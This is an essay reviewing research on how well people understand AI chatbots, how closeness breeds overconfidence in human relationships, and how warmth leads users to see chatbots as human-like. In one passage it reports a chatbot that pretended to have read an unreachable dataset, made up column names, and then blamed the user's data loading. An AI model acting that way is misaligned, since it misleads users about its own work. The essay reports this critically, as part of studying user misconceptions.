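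But the students also applied this theory where it doesn't hold. Many expected a repeated question to get the same answer if the sources had not changed, although the network normally picks its words partly at random. They also took a link beside a statement as proof that the statement came from that page. One student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and welcomed a citation that seemed to come from Britain's National Health Service. The website offered training in how to talk to people in distress, and the course happened to have "thyme" in its name. The student noticed this only when the interviewer asked what the website was about. Seymour and colleagues point out that a model can make the same kind of mistake in a citation as in its answer.

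In real conversations, people have asked chatbots for things they could not do. For *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched 11,429 conversations about programming from 2023 and 2024. The chatbot was free and could only read and write text, with no web access, no way to run programs and no memory of earlier sessions. A language model picked out conversations that might contain such requests, and the researchers read 754 of them by hand. In 450 of those, the user's request assumed an ability that the chatbot lacked.

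The most common assumption, in 221 conversations, was that the chatbot could open a web page. In 84, users expected it to run a program, and in 62 they wanted a picture or some other non-text output. Users assumed in only eight conversations that it remembered an earlier session, and in seven that it could reach their own computer, as when someone told it to copy code to the clipboard. These counts don't measure how common each belief is, because people who think a chatbot remembers them have little reason to say so while asking for help with a program, and some users may have been testing what it could do. The 450 conversations are only about 4% of those searched, though the automatic search probably missed some.

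Most of these requests would be reasonable today, since current assistants can often open links, run code and draw. What a user needs to know now depends on the product, the settings and sometimes the subscription. Someone who correctly learned in 2023 that chatbots can't read web pages may now be wrong about the assistant on her phone.

Lin describes two opposite mistakes about chatbot memory. Some people think of the assistant as a diary that learns from every conversation and keeps their secrets. Others think it produces each reply in isolation and that any continuity is a trick of the interface. Both mistakes affect privacy. People who believe that everything disappears may type in things they would never want a company to store. Those who believe that the model has absorbed their secrets may not realise that this information is probably in a stored profile or log, which they might be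 able to delete.

In the interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, some users thought that a chatbot's memory ends with the chat, some saw it as an extension of the model's training data, and others saw it as an active process that works on information. But many participants said that they didn't know how memory worked. The illusion of understanding is therefore not universal, even among people who use these products, and a direct question about one part of the system may be enough to get users to admit that they don't know how it works.

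People may also think of different AI products as one thing. Seymour and colleagues cite experimental work in which people tended to see separate AI agents as a single intelligence, even after evidence to the contrary. This belief has some basis for chatbots, because many apps with different names run on a small number of models. But two apps built on the same model can follow different hidden instructions, and one app doesn't normally have access to the notes that another has stored about a user. A woman who knows her assistant's habits well may therefore be surprised by her bank's chatbot, even if both run on the same model.

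The students' ideas about what counts as AI varied. One used "AI" and "language model" to mean the same thing, and another associated AI with a phone but not a laptop. Most called the software that chooses videos on TikTok "the algorithm" and did not count it as AI. The interviews covered only 20 students from one university, so they don't show how widespread these ideas are.

### Do frequent users know more?

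The best evidence on how understanding of AI varies with frequency of use comes from two American surveys. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, who said whether they understood the basics of how AI works and then judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The table shows the results alongside those of the Searchlight survey. The figures for people who don't use AI daily are calculated from the overall averages and the share of adults who do (27%).

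| Measure | Frequent users | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Say they understand the basics of AI (Rutgers) | 82% of daily users | about 50% of everyone else |
| Average score on 12 statements (Rutgers) | 49% for daily users | about 48% for everyone else |
| Know how a chatbot produces a reply (*How do people think AI works?*) | 27% of regular users | 28% of all adults |
| Know what AI "hallucination" means (*How do people think AI works?*) | 49% of users | 52% of non-users |

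Daily users were far more likely than everyone else to say that they understood the basics, but they scored only about one percentage point higher. If people could answer only "accurate" or "inaccurate", guessing would have earned 50%, so neither group showed any knowledge on average. If they could also say that they didn't know, the scores are less poor. The 82% is a share of people and the 49% is a share of statements, so the difference between them doesn't measure overconfidence. Comparing daily users with everyone else is more informative, because both groups faced the same questions.

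The Searchlight figures are consistent with this. The survey's margin of error was 3.2 percentage points for the whole sample and must be larger for users alone, so the differences of one and three points could easily be chance. The question about hallucination also partly tests vocabulary. About a fifth of people thought the word meant that the AI creates images in its mind, but someone who gets the word wrong may still know from experience that chatbots make things up. Frequent users did better on one question, about how AI learns to write, but so did college graduates, and the published figures don't separate the effect of frequent use from that of education.

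Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the Rutgers study, concludes that "use appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". The survey can't quite support that, because it compared different people at one time, and those who already felt comfortable with technology may have been the first to use AI every day. The participants also came from an online panel with quotas, not a random sample, and people who join such panels may use AI differently from other Americans. Elsayed and Verheyen similarly found that, before either task, students who rated their understanding of ChatGPT higher also said they were more likely to submit its text as their own work (a correlation of 0.40).

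Daily users may still have learned something that neither survey tested. Both surveys covered facts about AI, and neither had people predict which questions a particular assistant would get wrong. A woman who has used an assistant for eight months could get most of the 12 statements wrong and still predict well how it will handle her emails. The surveys also did not measure rapport.

There are good reasons why using chatbots might teach people so little about how they work. The students in the Copilot study learned to write prompts by trial and error, from friends and from social media, and arrived at contradictory rules. Some gave as much detail as they could because they thought detailed prompts produce detailed answers, while others kept their prompts short because they thought Copilot overlooks things in long ones. When an answer disappointed them, they often blamed their own wording.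 A user who does this can keep almost any theory of how the assistant works, since she can always blame a failure on a bad prompt. None of the 20 students asked Copilot how it produced its answers.

The chatbot may not correct users who are wrong about what it can do. O'Brien and colleagues found an explicit statement that the chatbot lacked an ability in only about a quarter of the conversations in which people expected web access, though their automatic count probably missed some milder hints. In other cases, the chatbot wrote as if it had read the page. One user gave it a link to a weather dataset and asked for a program to analyse the data. The chatbot couldn't open the link, so it made up column names for the month, day and hour, and the program failed. When the user reported the error, the chatbot replied that these columns didn't seem to exist and told the user to make sure that the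 dataset had loaded correctly. A user who followed this advice would have looked for a fault in the data, still believing that the chatbot had read it. Newer assistants that can open the file should make this particular mistake less often.

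## Does closeness between people create false confidence?

The surveys of chatbot users did not measure how close people felt to a chatbot, but psychologists have measured closeness between people and compared it with how well friends, roommates and couples really know each other. Much of the worry about rapport with chatbots is based on an analogy with those findings.

### Couples and roommates

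For *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception* (1997), Swann and Gill recruited 80 couples who had been dating for an average of a year and a half. One partner in each couple answered four questionnaires about themselves. In another room, the other partner predicted these answers, rated their confidence in the predictions from 0% to 100%, and estimated how many were exactly right. Both partners also answered questions about their involvement, such as how much they loved each other and how long they wanted the relationship to last. Swann and Gill excluded some couples, mostly those who lived together, leaving 57 (46 for the questions on sexual history).

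| Questionnaire | Questions | Exact matches expected | Exact matches made | Link between involvement and confidence | Link between involvement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual history | 10 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Self-esteem | 20 | 13.1 | 8.7 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Abilities and looks | 15 | 7.8 | 4.5 | 0.28 | −0.07 |
| Favourite activities | 37 | 21.8 | 10.8 | 0.49 | 0.16 |

The last two columns show how many standard deviations confidence or accuracy rose with each standard deviation of involvement, among couples who had been dating equally long. Accuracy here is the correlation within each couple between predicted and real answers. More involved people were more confident on all four questionnaires, and each of these links was statistically significant, but involvement had no statistically significant link with accuracy on any questionnaire.

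An enthusiastic person might give high ratings to everything, including their own predictions, so Swann and Gill checked whether the other partner's involvement also predicted confidence. On three of the four questionnaires, it did. The length of the relationship predicted confidence only about sexual history. So people's confidence depended more on how they felt about the relationship than on how long it had lasted, as it should if the hypothesis about rapport is right.

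The evidence that involvement doesn't improve accuracy is weaker. With 57 couples, a correlation must reach about 0.26 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a small improvement. Swann and Gill also measured accuracy by comparing people across couples. On that measure, more involved people were better at judging how much their partner enjoyed activities overall.

Confident people were hardly more accurate than doubtful ones on three of the questionnaires (the correlations between confidence and accuracy ran from −0.09 to 0.17). The exception was self-esteem, where the correlation was 0.53. But when Swann and Gill compared people's predictions with the answers of a randomly chosen stranger, the self-esteem predictions matched the stranger's answers almost as well as the partner's (0.49 against 0.59). People seem to have known when they were right mainly on a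 subject they could predict almost as well from their knowledge of people in general.

In a study of first impressions by Jeremy Biesanz and colleagues, summarised by Medical Xpress (2011), people felt more accurate when they described a new acquaintance as being like most people. They were more accurate, because most people are similar to most others. But highly confident people were no more accurate than moderately confident ones.

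Couples who feel they don't know each other may split up early, which would leave the confident ones in the longer relationships. Swann and Gill's second study avoided this problem by following 40 college roommates who had not known each other before the semester. Over six weeks, their average confidence rose from 63% to 70%. Their accuracy, measured as before, rose from about 0.42 to 0.47, which was not statistically significant. Roommates who were more involved with each other were more confident (correlations of 0.46 to 0.63) but not reliably more accurate. By the end, the roommates thought they had predicted about 20 of 34 answers exactly, but they had predicted only about 10.

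This is good evidence that the roommates were overconfident, but it doesn't show that they learned nothing from getting to know each other. Accuracy rose a little, and a study of 40 people would often miss a real improvement of that size. We also can't say that confidence rose faster than accuracy, because a gain of seven percentage points and a gain of 0.05 in a correlation are in different units.

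### How uninformative detail raises confidence

Swann and Gill attribute this false confidence to the richer impressions people form of each other as they become closer. A rich impression contains a lot of information that fits together. People take this richness as a sign that they are right, although a rich impression can still be wrong.

In Swann and Gill's third study, 55 people spent five minutes describing their dating partner's personality. Two judges rated how much information each description contained and how well it hung together, and a computer timed how quickly people predicted their partner's answers to questionnaires. People in longer and more involved relationships had richer impressions, and people with richer impressions were more confident. Once the researchers took richness into account, the relationship's length and involvement added nothing to the prediction of confidence.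 The partners took no part, so the study could not measure accuracy. It also can't rule out that being confident led people to write fuller descriptions.

Gill, Swann and Silvera (1998), in *On the Genesis of Confidence*, tested the causal claim experimentally. Students watched a videotaped interview with a stranger and then predicted the stranger's answers about sexual history, abilities and looks. All saw the same footage, but some heard only about the stranger's studies, career plans and home town. Others also heard the stranger agree or disagree with 15 statements, such as "If I do poorly on a test, I feel miserable." The experimenters told some students in advance which traits they would have to judge, so they could organise what they heard around those traits. Students who had both the extra statements and the list of traits were more confident than the rest. From their experiments,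 Gill and colleagues conclude that richer impressions raise confidence even when they are no more accurate.

In one of their examples, a man wonders whether his business partner is honest. The partner is stealing from the company, but the man doesn't know it. He knows that the partner attends his church, returned some borrowed office equipment, and is devoted to his family, and he fits these details into a picture of a decent person. When somebody asks whether the partner can be trusted, the answer comes to him quickly and easily, and he takes this ease as a sign that it is right.

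The man's mistake is to count details that are about as common among thieves as among honest people. In probability theory, a detail should change his opinion only as follows:

odds of honesty after = odds before × (probability of the detail if honest ÷ probability if dishonest).

If a thief would be just as likely as an honest partner to attend church, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Suppose the man starts out 50% sure that his partner is honest and learns five details of this kind, but believes each is 1.5 times as likely in an honest partner as in a thief. His odds rise to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which makes him 88% sure when he should still be at 50%.

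In another experiment, Gill and colleagues found that people formed richer impressions when given information that was relevant or merely seemed so, but not when it was plainly irrelevant. Hearing that a man likes mystery films may make people surer of their opinion of his intelligence, while hearing his height should not. They also point out that recalling an impression many times makes it come to mind more easily without making it more accurate. Someone who thinks about a friend every day could therefore grow more confident without learning anything new.

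The students in these experiments had no relationship with the person on the tape. If detail alone raises confidence, people who use a chatbot a lot could become overconfident without feeling any rapport with it. Rapport could still matter by leading people to seek out more detail and work harder to make it fit together, which is how Swann and Gill think involvement works in couples.

### Friends, spouses and strangers

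Closeness can also make people pay less attention to how another person's point of view differs from their own. In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2011) had pairs of students sit on opposite sides of a 16-slot grid of objects. One student, the director, told the other, the follower, which objects to move. Five slots were closed on the director's side, so only the follower could see what was in them. For example, both students could see a computer mouse, but only the follower could see a toy mouse. When the director said "the mouse", the follower knew that the director could not mean the toy.

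Eye-tracking showed that followers glanced at the hidden object about equally often whether the director was a friend (63%) or a stranger (65%). With a friend, though, they took longer to correct themselves and moved the wrong object in 24% of trials, compared with 15% with a stranger. Savitsky and colleagues conclude that people start from their own point of view with everyone, but correct for it less with friends because they assume that friends see things as they do. The experiment shows that closeness can make people do worse, at least on a task where knowing the other person doesn't help, but it did not measure confidence.

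Savitsky and colleagues measured confidence in 24 married couples, who had been married for an average of 14 years. Two couples at a time sat in a circle facing away from one another. One person said an ambiguous phrase, such as "What have you been up to?", and tried to convey one of four meanings, such as annoyance that someone was late. The other three guessed which one. Speakers expected their spouse to understand more phrases than the strangers did, but spouses' and strangers' scores did not differ significantly. On a scale from 0 to 10, speakers' confidence that they had been understood averaged 6.27 for their spouse and 5.00 for strangers. Listeners' confidence that they had understood averaged 6.17 for their spouse and 5.18 for strangers. Neither the speakers' nor the listeners' confidence was related to how well people did.

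The listeners' ratings are more relevant to chatbots because they show how confident people were that they understood someone else. The speakers rated their confidence that they were understood, which is closer to rapport. Like the speakers, the listeners were about one point more confident with a spouse than with a stranger.

Spouses may understand each other better in daily life than they did in this game. The experimenters chose which meaning a speaker had to convey, so a wife could not use her knowledge of what her husband usually means. At home, if he is often suspicious and rarely plans surprise parties, she can guess well from that alone. The spouses may have been relying on this skill even though it didn't help in the experiment. With only 12 sessions, the study could also have missed a small advantage for spouses. In a similar game with 60 students, friends understood slightly more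 than strangers, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Speakers expected a much larger difference.

These experiments did not randomly assign people to be close, so something else about them could explain the results. Savitsky and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that comes closer to testing cause. Groups that had done a friendship-building exercise overestimated how well they could communicate covertly, more so than groups of strangers. *Familiarity breeds overconfidence* (Van Der Wege, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2021) followed up the work on spouses by examining two possible components of closeness, shared group membership and shared experience. Only shared experience has an obvious equivalent for a chatbot user, who has a long record of past conversations with the assistant. The tendency may start early, since the University of Konstanz's *Closeness-communication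 bias* describes a study in which children aged four to six overestimated what their caregivers knew.

People also overestimate their understanding without special closeness. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Lau and colleagues (2022) had 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers play a similar game. Listeners picked the right meaning 44% of the time but thought they had 85% of the time. Americans who knew no Chinese then heard recordings of the same phrases and were given the wording and the four possible meanings in English. They were right 35% of the time, a little better than the 25% expected from guessing, but thought they were right 65% of the time.

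These gaps probably overstate the illusion. After each phrase, listeners were asked whether they had chosen correctly and could answer only yes or no. A listener who felt 60% sure of every answer would reasonably say "yes" every time and so appear to expect a perfect score. Savitsky and colleagues avoided this by asking speakers to estimate the number of correct guesses. In real conversations, people can also ask what the other person meant, which Lau and colleagues acknowledge may remove some misunderstandings.

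Familiar sounds alone can raise confidence. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026) randomly assigned Mandarin speakers to hear phrases in either a related Chinese dialect or Spanish, neither of which they spoke. Everyone saw a translation first, so they all knew what the words meant. Listeners to the dialect chose the right meaning 30% of the time and listeners to Spanish 32%, not a significant difference. Yet listeners to the dialect thought they were right 83% of the time, compared with 77% for listeners to Spanish. The yes-or-no question may have exaggerated this difference, but listeners to the dialect also rated their confidence higher on a 7-point scale. A chatbot writes in its user's own language, usually without awkward phrases, so it has this kind of familiarity from the first message.

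### What closeness does teach

Friends and partners do learn real things about each other. *A longitudinal study of the development of emotional deception detection* followed 45 pairs of new friends. One friend in each pair was filmed watching pleasant and unpleasant clips while showing real or faked emotions, and the other watched the video and guessed the true emotion. People judged their friends' emotions more accurately than strangers', and among close friends this advantage grew from the first month to the sixth. Most of the improvement came from a change in how the filmed friend communicated, rather than from the other friend getting better at reading faces.

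People who know each other also work together more easily. *What is Functional Communication?*, a paper on rehabilitation for people with language difficulties, cites an experiment by Boyle and colleagues in which familiar pairs communicated more efficiently on a joint task than strangers did. The familiar pairs used more words but interrupted and talked over each other less.

Perhaps the most important objection comes from Swann and Gill themselves. They had tested whether people knew their partner's behaviour and opinions across the whole of life, including parts they had never seen. People mostly need to know how a partner will behave with them, which is easier, and here confidence may well match accuracy. A wife may be wrong about how her husband behaves at work but right about how he will react if she forgets his birthday. In *On What It Means to Know Someone*, Gill and Swann (2004)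 found support for this idea, which they call pragmatic accuracy. Members of a group agreed more about how another member would behave in situations familiar to the group than in unfamiliar ones. A second study, of how well romantic partners knew each other's views of themselves, also supported it.

### Does the analogy hold for chatbots?

In these studies, partners predicted each other's answers and listeners guessed what speakers meant, which is closest to predicting what a chatbot will do. The studies didn't ask people to explain how a partner's brain produces opinions. They therefore bear on whether the woman who talks to her assistant every day is too sure of what it will do. For her beliefs about how it works inside, studies of how well people understand zippers and bicycles are a better comparison.

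The strongest reason to expect more overconfidence with chatbots is that people's intuitions come from dealing with other people. Couples could rely on what they knew about people in general. When Swann and Gill compared predictions with a random stranger's answers, the correlations were still between 0.24 and 0.49. With a chatbot, this background knowledge can mislead. A colleague who explains a contract clause clearly and in detail has usually read other contracts, so the quality of the explanation is evidence that it is correct. A language model can produce an incorrect explanation that is just as clear and detailed. These qualities are therefore weaker evidence when the explanation comes from a model, but a user accustomed to judging people may give them the same weight.

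People do carry at least one such habit over to chatbots. In *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, Petrasch and Jucks (2026) showed 327 students short scenes in which someone talks to a chatbot. In one, Hannah asks how long the cafeteria is open, goes there and finds it closed. She tells the chatbot, in a neutral voice, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." The chatbot has no access to the fact that the cafeteria was closed, yet in scenes like this, students answered 36% of the time that it had taken the remark as sarcastic. They gave that answer only 1% of the time when the chatbot's information had been correct and the remark was sincere. Experience with chatbots and frequency of use made no detectable difference.

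The students were more realistic when predicting the chatbot's replies. In only 18% of their predictions for the sarcastic scenes did they expect it to apologise or otherwise reply as if it had noticed the sarcasm, compared with 4% for the sincere scenes. Some students may have thought the chatbot understood more than its replies would show, although the order of the questions could also explain the gap. The experiment didn't include human listeners, so it can't show whether people make this mistake more often with chatbots. It also measured what people think a chatbot understands, and the students had no relationship with the one in the scenes.

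A chatbot's trained manner strengthens the worry in one way and weakens it in another. Years of patience from a friend are evidence about the friend's character, but a chatbot's patience is largely a result of training that rewarded the replies people preferred. If the assistant is just as warm when it is wrong as when it is right, its warmth is like the business partner's churchgoing, and the woman should ignore it when she forecasts errors. But warmth seems relevant to reliability, and details that seem relevant are the ones that make an impression richer. On the other hand, a trained manner is fairly consistent. If she notices that her assistant softens harsh emails or gives in too easily when she objects, she has learned something real about it, and thousands of other users can confirm it, whereas nobody can check their impression of a husband that way.

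Chatbots also adapt to the user, based on the current conversation and stored notes. If the woman writes casually, the reply is likely to be casual, and if she gives her side of a quarrel at work, the advice may take that side for granted. She may come to feel that she and the chatbot see things the same way, which is the assumption that makes friends less careful in the account by Savitsky and colleagues. Adaptation helped the new friends in the deception study because it made the friend's feelings easier to recognize. A chatbot that picks up the woman's vocabulary will be easier to understand, but that doesn't make its factual errors easier to spot.

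Friends change too, but seldom overnight. When a company replaces the model behind an assistant, the name, voice and notes about the user's family can stay the same while the pattern of errors changes. If the user's confidence comes from how detailed her impression of the assistant is, it should survive the update, because the impression is just as detailed as before, even though some of it is now out of date. An update that noticeably changes the assistant's tone might help by making her cautious again.

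Two differences weaken the worry. The first is that the woman can get better evidence about a chatbot than about a person. The couples in Swann and Gill's study had to judge large parts of each other's lives that they had never witnessed, while she has seen both sides of every conversation with her assistant. She can also look up whether an answer was right, or ask the same question ten times and compare the replies. But she learns nothing from a wrong answer unless she checks it.

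The second is that the user knows the chatbot is a machine. Friends assume they see things alike because they often do. A user who keeps in mind that her assistant is nothing like her might watch it as carefully as she would a stranger, however pleasant she finds it. Only experiments with chatbots can settle whether closeness reduces that caution.

If the analogy holds, she should be most overconfident when she gives the assistant a new kind of task. Savitsky and colleagues mention a chef and his sous-chef who could run a kitchen with a raised eyebrow. Their closeness probably did improve communication in that kitchen, and the danger was in assuming it would work as well elsewhere. After eight months of emails and meal plans, the woman may be right about how her assistant will handle an email, but she is more likely to be wrong if she gives it the lease on her flat and relies on the same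 feeling to judge whether it has missed something.

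## How does rapport lead people to see a chatbot as a person?

People can feel close to a chatbot while knowing that it is a machine. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 492 students in Germany. For about 15 minutes, each student answered questions in writing, reading a partner's answer to each question after giving their own. Psychologists designed this procedure to make strangers feel close quickly. Some pairs got small-talk questions, while others got deeper ones, such as what their most treasured memory was.

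The researchers had collected the partner's answers beforehand, so no partner was there. The answers came from six people in a laboratory and from PaLM 2, a Google language model that the researchers had asked to invent six students and answer for them. Before and after the main questions, the students taking part chose one of nine pictures of overlapping circles to show how close they felt to the partner.

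In the first experiment, all 322 students believed they were writing to a human. Closeness rose by just over one point on the nine-point scale, whether a person or the model had written the answers. After the deeper questions, students who had read the model's answers felt closer to their partner (4.48) than those who had read a real person's (3.85). After small talk, the two groups did not differ significantly.

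Self-disclosure probably explains the model's advantage. Its answers to the deeper questions contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and students felt closer to partners who used more of these words (a correlation of 0.24). People risk embarrassment when they tell a stranger something personal, a risk that didn't apply to the students PaLM 2 invented. The human answers came from only six people, though, so the comparison doesn't show that models are better than people at making friends.

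In the second experiment, the researchers told another 170 students that their partner was an AI. These students read the same answers as students who believed the partner was human, so only the label differed. Average closeness was 3.72 with the AI label and 4.17 with the human one. Students also wrote less when they believed their partner was an AI (182 words against 198), which Kleinert and colleagues interpret as lower motivation to engage.

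The published figures suggest that much of the AI label's effect on closeness came before the deeper questions began. Closeness rose almost as much with the AI label (1.03 points) as with the human one (1.21), a difference of 0.18. Students with the AI label ended up 0.45 points less close to their partner, so about 0.27 of that gap must have existed at the first measurement, when they knew only the partner's name, age, home town and subject.

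### Responsiveness and memory

Those students grew closer to a partner who never responded to anything they wrote, but a real chatbot does respond, and this seems to matter a good deal. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports two experiments by Alessia Telari, Alessandro Gabbiadini and Paolo Riva. In the first, 163 people in Italy talked with a chatbot for eight minutes about anything they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot warm and empathetic for one group and factual for another, while a third group used its default style. People who talked to the warm version felt closer to it and thought it more capable of feeling emotions. People rated the default and factual versions similarly.

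In the second experiment, with 158 people, the chatbot asked either small-talk questions or deeper ones. Its tone affected how close people felt to it more than the depth of the questions did. Deeper questions increased closeness only indirectly, by getting people to disclose more. People who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive, and those who found it more responsive felt closer to it. These last two links are less certain than the effect of tone, because feeling close to a chatbot may itself lead people to rate it as more responsive.

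Memory could well add to the effect. An assistant that asks how the user's sister is doing appears to have listened and cared enough to remember. But all these conversations took place in a single sitting, so we can't tell from them how much memory contributes or whether closeness lasts for eight months.

### Warmth and human-likeness

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, intentions or feelings to something nonhuman. A few warm sentences are enough to increase it. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 two short conversations between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored their ideas. In the relational version, the chatbot wrote that it was proud of the student and added, "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the transparent version, it gave similar advice in a neutral tone and mentioned that AI doesn't experience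 feelings.

On 5-point scales, the adolescents rated the relational chatbot as more human-like than the other version (4.03 against 3.30), emotionally closer (3.62 against 2.83) and more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.64). Kim and colleagues conclude that both versions seemed similarly helpful, but the relational chatbot also scored higher on helpfulness (4.29 against 3.88), by a wider margin than on trust. The adolescents may therefore have trusted it more partly because its advice seemed better.

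The adolescents still saw the transparent chatbot as fairly human-like despite the disclaimer, rating it above the middle of the scale. This may be partly because the disclaimer's sentence denying that AI has feelings went on to say that "it knows being ignored can be upsetting", which describes a machine in human terms.

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people chat with Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 of them, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence to a low, medium or high level. Each of these 58 people tried all nine combinations and rated each one on 7-point scales. The table shows how much the average rating changed between the lowest and highest levels.

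| Rating | Effect of more warmth | Effect of more competence |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | +1.31 | no significant effect |
| Closeness | +0.76 | +0.41 |
| Similarity to the user | +1.03 | +0.77 |
| Trust | +0.60 | +2.31 |
| Usefulness | +0.53 | +3.02 |

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, and competence increased people's trust the most. Most of the change was between the low and medium levels, so avoiding coldness seems to matter more than being extremely friendly. The other 57 people talked to versions that differed in empathy. They found the chatbot more human-like when it seemed to share or understand their feelings, but they trusted it more only when it seemed to understand their feelings.

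Personal topics also made the chatbot seem more human. In the warmth and competence group, people who discussed healthy living or relationships rated its human-likeness 4.09 on average, compared with 3.32 among those who discussed biology or history. The woman who tells her assistant about bad days at work is therefore more likely than a colleague who uses it only for spreadsheets to see it as a person, though she will not necessarily trust its spreadsheets more than he does.

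It's less clear that feeling close to a chatbot causes people to see it as a person. In these experiments, a warm style made people feel closer to the chatbot and see it as more human-like, so either effect could have led to the other, or the style could have produced each separately. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) cites research in which people attributed more of a mind to those they liked, but this is also a correlation. Kleinert and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction, since students felt closer to the same words when labels led them to think a human had written them.

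If a chatbot's style leads people to see it as a person, plainer wording should reduce anthropomorphism even among users who are already attached to it, but if closeness is the cause, the change may come too late for those users.

### The desire to understand

In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of when people anthropomorphize. One factor is how readily something brings human beings to mind. People know more about being human than about anything else, and they apply this knowledge to things that resemble them. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* lists a human-like voice, gestures and apparent membership of the user's own group as robot features that have this effect. A chatbot can bring people to mind even without a face, because it writes "I" and answers questions, which until recently only people could do.

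Another factor is the need for company. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* confirmed among 178 people that those who were lonelier attributed more human traits to things such as an alarm clock that moves away from the sleeper. Reminding people of a close, supportive relationship reduced this tendency. The adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot also had poorer relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the transparent one or liked both. This complicates comparing users who feel rapport with users who don't, because loneliness could make people both seek closeness with a chatbot and see it as a person.

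The remaining factor is effectance motivation, the desire to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. It could explain why seeing a person in something might feel like understanding it. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) illustrates this with an experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 30 people an animation of shapes moving around a screen. All but one described it as a human drama. Heider observed that the film was chaotic if one saw only movements, but made sense once one attributed motives to the shapes. The viewers found this explanation satisfying, although the shapes had no motives.

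*Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people anthropomorphize more when they have a greater need to explain something. The more often people's computers broke down, the more of a mind they attributed to them. In three experiments, people also attributed more mental states to unpredictable gadgets and robots than to predictable ones. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* gives the everyday example of a driver who gives no thought to a car that starts but gets angry at one that won't, as if it had a mind.

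An unpredictable robot may seem more human simply because people are unpredictable. Another of the experiments avoids this problem by showing everyone videos of a robot but offering only some of them money for predicting what it would do. Those offered money rated the robot as more human-like. The robot was no less predictable for them, so they probably saw it as more human-like because they wanted to predict it.

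The most relevant experiment tested whether anthropomorphism satisfies this wish. People watched short films of a set of moving shapes, a puppy, an alarm clock on wheels and a humanoid robot. They were told to describe two of these as if they were human and the other two objectively. After each description, they rated how well they understood the subject of the film and how well they felt they could predict it. Their ratings were higher for the two they had described in human terms.

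This is direct evidence that treating something as human can raise self-rated understanding. But the design doesn't show which kind of writing changed the ratings. Describing a robot objectively is somewhat like the explanation task that Rozenblit and Keil used to make people notice gaps in their knowledge, so the objective descriptions may have lowered people's confidence while the descriptions in human terms left it unchanged. A third set of films that people rated without writing anything would have helped to settle this. The researchers also combined the questions about understanding and prediction into one measure of "mastery", so the result can't show whether people felt they knew how the robot worked or only what it would do next.

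The experiment also did not test whether people's predictions were right. Waytz calls the evidence preliminary and asks whether someone who treats a chess computer as a person is any more likely to beat it. People may predict too much continuity. Waytz cites research in which describing the stock market in human terms made people feel its current trend was more likely to continue.

*The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* suggests that unpredictable behaviour may lead people to see a mind, and that seeing a mind may in turn make the behaviour seem more predictable. If so, a chatbot's mistakes won't necessarily make users less confident that they understand it. When her assistant gives a strange answer, the woman may decide that it "got confused" or "was trying too hard to please". This feels like an explanation, but it doesn't help her predict which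 other questions will get strange answers.

People can see a chatbot as a person without feeling any rapport with it. Someone who finds a chatbot infuriating may explain its behaviour in human terms just as readily as someone who likes it. Explaining it this way may well make people more confident that they understand it, since a person is much easier to think about than a network with billions of weights.

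### Machine, tool or companion

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed how people saw chatbots without having them talk to one. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. Each video was under five minutes long and used a different approach, based on Daniel Dennett's work, to explain a complex system.

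The machine video used what Dennett calls the physical stance, which explains behaviour by its causes, and described how a language model chooses each word. The tool video used the design stance, which explains a thing by its purpose, and covered what chatbots are good for and how to word a request. The companion video used the intentional stance, which explains behaviour by beliefs and desires, and told viewers that talking to a language model is like talking to a close friend "who truly cares about you".

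Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The average was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the companion video mentioned, so viewers had generalized beyond what the video said.

| Capacities | Example | After the companion video | Other groups |
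|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | Having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | Feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

Few people concluded that a chatbot is fully a person. Even after the companion video, average ratings were near the bottom of the scale for emotional capacities and only 2.62 for human-likeness. Seeing a chatbot as a person is a matter of degree, and people can credit it with a good memory while denying that it gets tired. Similarly, the Sentience Institute's *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* reports that, across four experiments with 2,702 people, written descriptions of an AI as able to feel led people to attribute more thought to it as well as more emotion.

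The confidence ratings give less support to the idea that seeing a person feels like understanding. People who watched any of the videos were more confident in their ratings of the 40 capacities (4.95) than people who watched none (4.47). Chen and colleagues report this comparison for the three videos combined and conclude that information of any kind can raise confidence. Nobody can say whether the extra confidence was justified, because there is no agreed answer to whether a language model has capacities such as intentions.

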